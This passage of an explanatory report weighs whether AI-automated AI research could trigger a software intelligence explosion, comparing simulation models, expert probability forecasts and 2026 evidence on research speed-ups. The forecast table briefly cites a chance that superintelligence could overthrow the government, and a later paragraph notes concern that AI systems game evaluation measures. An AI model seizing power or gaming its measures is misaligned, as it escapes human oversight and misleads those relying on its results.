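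Cunningham and colleagues also apply the economic loop to a single company, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips and data for the next models. They think this is already happening. The loop relieves shortages of training and experiment compute, but only as fast as suppliers can make chips and build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

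### What the percentages measure

| Model | What it holds fixed | Compute bottleneck included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | All hardware, after AI has taken over all research | Experiment compute, with no ceiling on the pace; training time in a variant | 57% of draws fit three years of progress into one, and 18% fit in ten |
| Tadepalli | Inference compute and human researchers | Inference compute only | 49% of draws lead to self-sustaining acceleration |
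| Cunningham and colleagues | Human labour, data and all compute | All three kinds in theory, but the calibration does not estimate them separately | The loop has a little over half the strength it needs |
| Davidson and colleagues | Neither hardware nor economic output | Compute can grow through research and investment | Singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of other research |

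The percentages describe different events, so averaging them would not give the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden count how much progress fits into a year, even if the pace is falling. A draw with an r of 0.8 and an initial speed-up of 32 can reach three years of progress in well under a year while slowing down throughout. Tadepalli counts any sustained acceleration, however gradual. With returns of 1.07, a λ of 0.5 and efficiency now doubling every nine months, each doubling would take about 2% less time than the last, and efficiency would take more than 30 years to become infinite.

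The percentages also depend on conditions that may not occur. Davidson and Houlden assume full automation of AI research, so a forecaster would have to multiply their 57% by the probability that full automation happens.

The ranges for the inputs are judgements, and changing their width changes the percentages without any new evidence. If Davidson and Houlden had drawn the initial speed-up from 1 to 64 instead of 2 to 32, the median would still be 8, but the share of draws that start fast enough for ten years of progress in one year would rise from 17% to 28%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not a probability.

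The 57% and 49% figures are for different events, so their closeness doesn't mean that the two simulations confirm each other. Both simulations also leave out the possibility that scarce near-frontier experiments cap the pace of research, and averaging their results would not fix that omission.

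## What informed observers conclude, and why they differ

Expert forecasts are weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, because nobody has seen one and many of the forecasters helped produce the research they are judging. Anson Ho co-wrote several of the main estimates of software progress, Tom Davidson co-wrote one of the simulations, and Ege Erdil co-wrote the study of chess programs. When forecasters agree, it may be because they rely on the same few papers. But people who work with AI models also know things nobody has turned into data, such as how often an idea that works in a small model fails in a large one.

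### Probabilities of different events

In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho expected automated research to speed up AI progress but doubted that it would cause a runaway acceleration, because compute bottlenecks would probably be strong.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been sceptical too. In 2025, he and Matthew Barnett wrote the Epoch AI essay that used American manufacturing data to argue that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In November 2026, Erdil said in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the evidence did not justify a high probability of an explosion. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI companies are close to automating their research and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

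In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the chances of a software intelligence explosion were about even, after a rough calculation put the feedback loop near the threshold. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, forecast how powerful future AI systems would be in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

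| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | AI research on fixed hardware can raise effective compute more than 500-fold above trend | about 50% |
| Davidson | 2025 | Effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Ho | February 2026 | Software efficiency grows 100,000-fold in a year, once AI does AI research | about 15% |
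| Erdil | November 2026 | Within three years, AI makes something like ten years of progress in six months on fixed compute | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same event | over 50% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Within a year, superintelligence could overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | about 33% |

Ho leans against a software intelligence explosion and Davidson takes the prospect more seriously, but their estimates hardly conflict. They were judging nearly the same event, and Ho's 15% falls inside Davidson's range.

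Erdil's figure may imply more confidence in the feedback loop than Ho's similar figure. Ho assumes that AI has already taken over AI research, whereas Erdil's figure also reflects the chance that this takes longer than three years. If the chance of AI taking over in that time were 40%, for example, Erdil's 10–20% would correspond to 25–50% once AI was doing the research. Erdil's event is also more extreme. It requires ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speed-up, whereas Ho's event needs a fivefold one at Ho's rate of software progress.

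Greenblatt's event has no deadline. A 500-fold gain equals about five years of software progress at the 3.5-fold annual rate Greenblatt assumed, but less than three years at Ho's rate. If software progress is faster than Greenblatt thought, reaching the same threshold is less dramatic.

### The weight given to recent acceleration

Many of these views shifted during 2026, mostly towards faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that Greenblatt's view changed in February and March because several new models had done better than Greenblatt expected, and AI systems were completing software engineering projects that would take people months or years, provided that the systems could easily check the results. Greenblatt raised the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under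 30%. This forecast doesn't address whether progress would then keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised and changed his views only slightly, because he had already concluded from companies' statements that research was accelerating.

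The AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes to its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather use only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

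Ajeya Cotra's median date for a similar milestone had been early 2030, according to Greenblatt's post. On 6 November, Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, reasoning that researchers must have sped up far more than overall progress had. Cotra wrote that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Most of the dispute over compute is about whether it will.

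Patel's views also changed over about three months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. The main reasons were AI's rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already speeding up research inside companies. The OpenAI researchers in the top tenth for AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

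These company figures show how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make progress. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. A sevenfold rise in spending on agents fits that argument as well as it fits Patel's. But Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, which is hard to maintain after METR's assessment, even though a doubling is far from runaway acceleration.

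Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI automating research soon, but only moderately towards a software intelligence explosion afterwards. Better models seem to have added much more research labour than Davidson had expected for their gain in capability. The evidence also counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster. But it does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson concluded that an explosion "could still go either way".

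In February, by contrast, Ho had become less confident in an explosion after reviewing the training experiments on scale-dependent innovations. METR's findings do little to address that concern, because Anthropic's training compute was not constant during the acceleration. Someone could therefore accept everything METR found, expect automated research in 2027 and still agree with Ho. In a later post, Davidson disagrees with Ho about scale dependence, arguing that it would probably slow an explosion only slightly, given how AI companies seem to measure their progress.

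### Trust in economic models

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the factor at less than two. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could lead to a different conclusion.

Greenblatt's estimate from early 2025 shows how easily such calculations can end up on the other side of the threshold. Greenblatt assumed that each year research compute grew fourfold and effective labour 1.6-fold, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Research input then grows by

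0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

a year. Software progress of 3.5 times a year is ln 3.5, or 1.25, so the returns to research are about 1.5. With compute fixed, only labour's share of the input can grow, which reduces the result to 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. Greenblatt had originally used a faulty formula that favoured an explosion, and agreed that this correction from a reader seemed right.

Using Ho's rate of 10x a year instead of 3.5x raises the result to 1.65. Greenblatt also came to think that each doubling of training efficiency is probably worth about two doublings of research labour, because companies can use the added efficiency to build more capable systems. That change alone would turn 0.9 into 1.8. A forecaster who trusts the equation could reasonably move from doubt to confidence after either change, while one who thinks it leaves out the real bottleneck would hardly move.

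Lifland and colleagues kept using their model after the November surprise. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They could not reach strong conclusions about why the original model had been wrong, so the February 2027 date deserves less confidence than the simpler extrapolations.

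Several forecasters' predictions thus proved too slow in 2026, which is a reason to take fast scenarios seriously. But those predictions were about how soon AI would speed up research in companies that were still buying chips. No forecast of what would happen with fixed hardware has yet been proved right or wrong.

### What researchers say about small experiments

Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has worked at a scale that public experiments do not reach. Paino has remarked that many innovations disappoint at large scale, but this doesn't show what share of ideas fail or whether better researchers could have predicted the failures.

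The problem Paino describes is that small tests give researchers too many promising ideas, and large tests have to eliminate the bad ones. Suppose 100 ideas pass a small test but only 10 work in a large model. A company would need 100 large tests to find those 10, or 55 if its researchers could recognise half of the failures in advance. Adding a million researchers who were no better at spotting failures would mostly lengthen the queue for large tests. A different problem arises when an innovation shows no benefit until models are large, because the company might never run the large test.

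One NanoGPT contestant whom METR interviewed, by contrast, found ideas scarcer than compute. The two accounts are compatible, because the contest tests and scores every idea on the same small model. Contestants never have to check whether an improvement would also work on a much larger one.

Asking researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them can't show whether research has a maximum pace. From guesses and some poll questions, Greenblatt estimated that they would work about 2.5 times more slowly after adapting. This estimate fits a Cobb-Douglas formula in which compute has a weight of 0.4 and research has no maximum pace. It fits an elasticity of 0.7 equally well if compute's starting weight is about 0.29, but then even unlimited labour could make research only about 19 times as fast.

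### Whether better researchers would find ways round the limits

Ho doubts that there are many easy ways round the training-compute bottleneck, since people would probably have found them already. Patel's essay contains a counterexample from the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who told Patel that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, when many researchers already knew that its central mechanism, attention, was useful. If people took two years to use such a valuable idea properly, their failure to find easy ways round the bottleneck is weaker evidence than Ho suggests. Patel thinks AI systems are well suited to this kind of discovery because they are persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. In tests so far, though, they have mostly combined or refined known methods.

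Patel also compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous problems without being able to ask deep new questions. AI companies mainly want methods that work, so Patel expects skill at well-defined problems to matter even more in their research than in mathematics. Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure that AI systems cannot game is most of the work. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) proposes several measures, including prediction error on unseen text, how quickly an AI system masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on data up to 1700 can work out general relativity.

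These measures may answer Wu's objection, but they do not remove the need for compute. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, whereas testing a new training method means training a model. Greenblatt made this distinction in March, writing that research at AI companies typically requires either expensive tests or good judgement. When Greenblatt gave an AI system a research task that people had already optimised well, it spent most of its time on small adjustments and waited for many unproductive runs.

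Patel has a stronger reply on data. Patel says public training datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, work that machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in other fields. Automated researchers could take over that work too.

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, expects a smaller change. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI systems will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the resulting models dramatically different in nature. On this view, researchers who see AI transform their engineering work may be too quick to conclude that it will soon take over the rest of their job.

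Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They could be right about this even if a software intelligence explosion took place inside a company, because hospitals, courts and factories would still need time to change how they work.

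In a March post, Greenblatt wrote that the ability that would matter most for compute was getting more out of expensive experiments than top human experts do, and thought this was at least several years away. Seven months later, on TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best recruited experts. The tasks were small and had clear scores, so Greenblatt may still be right about frontier research, where a single failed experiment can occupy thousands of chips.
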